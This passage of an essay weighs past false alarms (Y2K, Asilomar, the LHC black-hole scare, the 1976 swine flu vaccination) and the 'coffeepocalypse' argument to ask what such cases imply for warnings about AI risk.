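*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on the computer bug at about $100 billion, the figure Pinker gives for the whole world. The senators thought the money was well spent because evidence from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced them that the threat was real. They were somewhat surprised, though, by how little went wrong in other countries. Forecasters had expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips embedded in machinery to fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to about 0.001 per cent.

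In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the Australian economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted, as he had said in the press before 2000. Italy's Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet the date change caused no serious trouble in either place. A leading consultancy had predicted that 35 per cent of all Y2K failures would happen during 1999, but nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year. Quiggin thinks the best forecast for 2000 was therefore that none would fail then either. He would have repaired most systems only when they broke.

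Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, takes the opposite view. He led the Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, and puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion. He lists serious faults that engineers found in time. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired, and a Swedish nuclear reactor shut down when its operators set the computers' clocks forward as a test. Engineers missed other faults. In January 2000, a system used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's dates of birth, so more than 150 pregnant women got wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

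Martyn Thomas also has an explanation for the countries that did little. Suppliers had already corrected many of the products those countries used, and new software tools had cut the cost of repairs from more than a dollar per line of code to a few cents. This weakens Quiggin's comparison, because some repairs had reached Italy too. But Thomas accepts that consultants, headline writers and religious sects exaggerated the threat.

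Both men had taken a side before 2000, and governments made no serious attempt afterwards to find out which of them was right. Quiggin later wrote in a blog post, *Y2K*, that sceptics like him had received "vindication, but no credit". The bug was real and some of the repairs prevented harm, but civilisation was probably never likely to collapse. The warning that planes would fall from the sky was therefore a false alarm, but the warning that many systems would fail unless somebody repaired them was true.

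The early limits on recombinant DNA research are an example of prudence without much evidence either way. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the result into living bacteria, but colleagues persuaded him to stop in case the bacteria escaped. AI Impacts recounts that a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California allowed most such research under strict guidelines, but ruled out experiments with highly dangerous organisms or genes for poisons.

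Berg later admitted that the biologists had overestimated the risks, but in 2015 he said that most of his committee had privately thought there was "little or no risk", though nobody could say it was zero. People who give a danger a small chance are not wrong if it never happens. We can also learn little about the forbidden experiments from the good record of the permitted ones. A sceptic who counts the episode simply as a false alarm has to ignore both points.

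### Why do lists of extinction warnings contain only false ones?

If a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. The selection effect that distorts the record of a single dangerous experiment therefore also distorts a list of such warnings.

Imagine 1,000 planets where people hear ten warnings of extinction. Suppose that each warning has a 10 per cent chance of being real and that nobody survives a real one. About 350 planets would still have people on them after the tenth warning, and a sceptic on any of these could accurately list ten doomsdays that never came. The list would look the same if each warning had a 1 per cent chance of being real, although about 900 planets would still have people on them.

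In the worked example, ten false alarms lowered the estimate from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Someone who thinks that our survival is no evidence of safety would leave it at 10 per cent, because survivors were bound to find that all ten alarms were false. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* defends the opposing view, that survival is ordinary evidence. On that view the sceptic's list of false alarms does lower the estimate, but only by half.

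A list of disasters that never happened could include one that was prevented because people heeded a true warning. Suppose Giddings and Mangano had found that the LHC would make dangerous black holes, and CERN had cancelled the machine. The Earth would still be intact, and someone writing about AI today could cite the cancelled collider as another false alarm.

For lesser disasters, people can record both kinds of warning, but they may not remember both equally well. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, suggested that we best remember stories in which experts were humiliatingly wrong. Disasters that experts prevented are less vivid, and another reader added that people misremember some of them, such as the depletion of the ozone layer, as cases where the experts were mistaken.

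### The argument from coffee

In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander responded to a version of the false-alarm argument that he called the "coffeepocalypse". Someone had argued in a social media thread that people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, and that AI would therefore turn out to be safe too. Alexander compared this to hearing that someone wrongly denied that halibut are fish, and concluding that AI is a fish too.

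He then looked for a better argument behind it. People might mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They might mean that the world never ends, but most of the warnings they cite were about many people dying, not everyone, and wars and epidemics have killed many people. Or they might mean that a confident warning can be mistaken. One example does show that, but few people claim to be completely certain about AI.

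Alexander thought the most plausible reading was that the example should remind us of many other panics over nothing. But another example can just as easily remind us of dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. The reminder is useful only if needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thought that proving this was somewhere between not yet done and impossible in principle. Hansen and Tickner had tried to count one of the two groups, and the disputes over their categories suggest that he was right about how difficult this is.

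Alexander also considered how people choose their examples. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a hundred things matter in a war, Russia is bound to be better at some of them, and a partisan will look for those, so the example is almost no evidence that Russia will win. It would be slight evidence if the person had picked one of the hundred at random. Similarly, the drop from 10 per cent to 9 in the worked example assumes that nobody chose the LHC because it was a false alarm. People who cite it usually did choose it for that reason, so even that small drop is too large.

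Alexander found the same fault on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed this story, but it too is a single example of people being wrong. In a footnote he added that coffee was a poor example of a false alarm anyway, because kings had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did plan revolutions in them.

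Alexander is right about single examples, but too quick to conclude that nobody could have a sensible reason for giving them. Some of his readers on Astral Codex Ten suggested better reasons. One proposed that people are using the rule of thumb that most threats do not materialise when the person describing them stands to gain from being believed. The typical case is a stranger who frightens you and then offers to sell you the remedy, like the salesman in Herman Melville's story "The Lightning-Rod Man". People learn this rule from experience, which may be why they feel betrayed when someone replies with a list of real dangers.

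This seems the best defence of the argument, because it gives people who cannot judge the technical claims some protection against fraud. But it is a rule about how much to trust a speaker, and it fits some alarms better than others. The people who sued over the LHC were asking judges to stop a machine, not selling a remedy. The rule suits an AI company that says its own product is the safe one, but not someone like Coxon, who gave up his shares, or academics who have nothing to sell.

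Other readers thought the argument was really about prediction in general, because people are bad at forecasting the distant future and the biggest events usually surprise everyone. One reader had a friend who would object that nobody predicted the Second World War or AIDS early enough to count as a success. This is a fair reason to distrust a detailed scenario with dates. But the claim that AI will be harmless is also a forecast, and it is not very reliable either if big events usually come as a surprise.

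A third defence came from a discussion of complaints about the young. Someone who quotes Plato on the bad manners of Athenian youth may have a good point, because if old people describe the young in the same words in every century, we can't tell from their complaints whether the young are getting worse. Similarly, fear of a new technology is poor evidence of danger if people would have felt it whether or not the technology was dangerous. Other readers replied that the usual quotation is fake and that Athens really was in decline.

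One objection in the same discussion was that ignorance explains fears about coffee and many other moral panics, but cannot explain the warnings of Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio. One reader thought a closer precedent would be the scientists who built the atomic bomb and then warned that nuclear weapons might end humanity, though nobody can yet say whether their warning was a false alarm.

### What did the collider alarm cost?

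Someone could accept all these objections and still say that taking every alarm seriously would do society too much harm. Pinker argues that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. He thinks, for example, that the great powers refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first partly because they want the option of using them against other supposed existential threats, such as cyberattacks. He also cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey does not show that the fear made them selfish, since people who already felt that way may also be gloomier about the future.

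The swine flu alarm of 1976, which Hansen and Tickner describe, is a clearer example of harm. One soldier died at a base in New Jersey and eleven others fell ill with a virus similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the country. About 40 million Americans had the injection before officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there had been 107 reported cases, including six deaths, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The government spent more than $100 million on the programme and paid $83 million in compensation.

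The alarm over the LHC did far less harm. According to Dacey, John Ellis told an audience in 2010 that colleagues had taken "months" out of their research to work on the black-hole question. The alarm does not appear to have delayed the machine. Courts refused to stop it, and the critics had nothing to do with the accident that put it out of action in September 2008. The worst harms were the threats against scientists and the reported suicide in India. The alarm also led physicists to develop a much better safety argument than they had in 2003.

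The two cases differ mostly in how people responded to the warning. Vaccinating 40 million people was bound to harm some of them if the vaccine had any rare side effect, while a few physicists doing calculations put nobody at risk. So the LHC scare is a poor example of a harmful false alarm. It suggests that investigating even an unlikely catastrophe can be well worth a few months of work.

Investigating AI will cost more, because no calculation seems likely to settle the question in a few months. Y2K may be a better guide here, since it led to hundreds of billions of dollars of spending and people still argue about it. But there are often less drastic choices than full action. In March 1976 one member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea. The organisers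 reasonably worried that a stored influenza vaccine would reach people too late, but storing it would have avoided the deaths. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* likewise asked for a way to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate halt.
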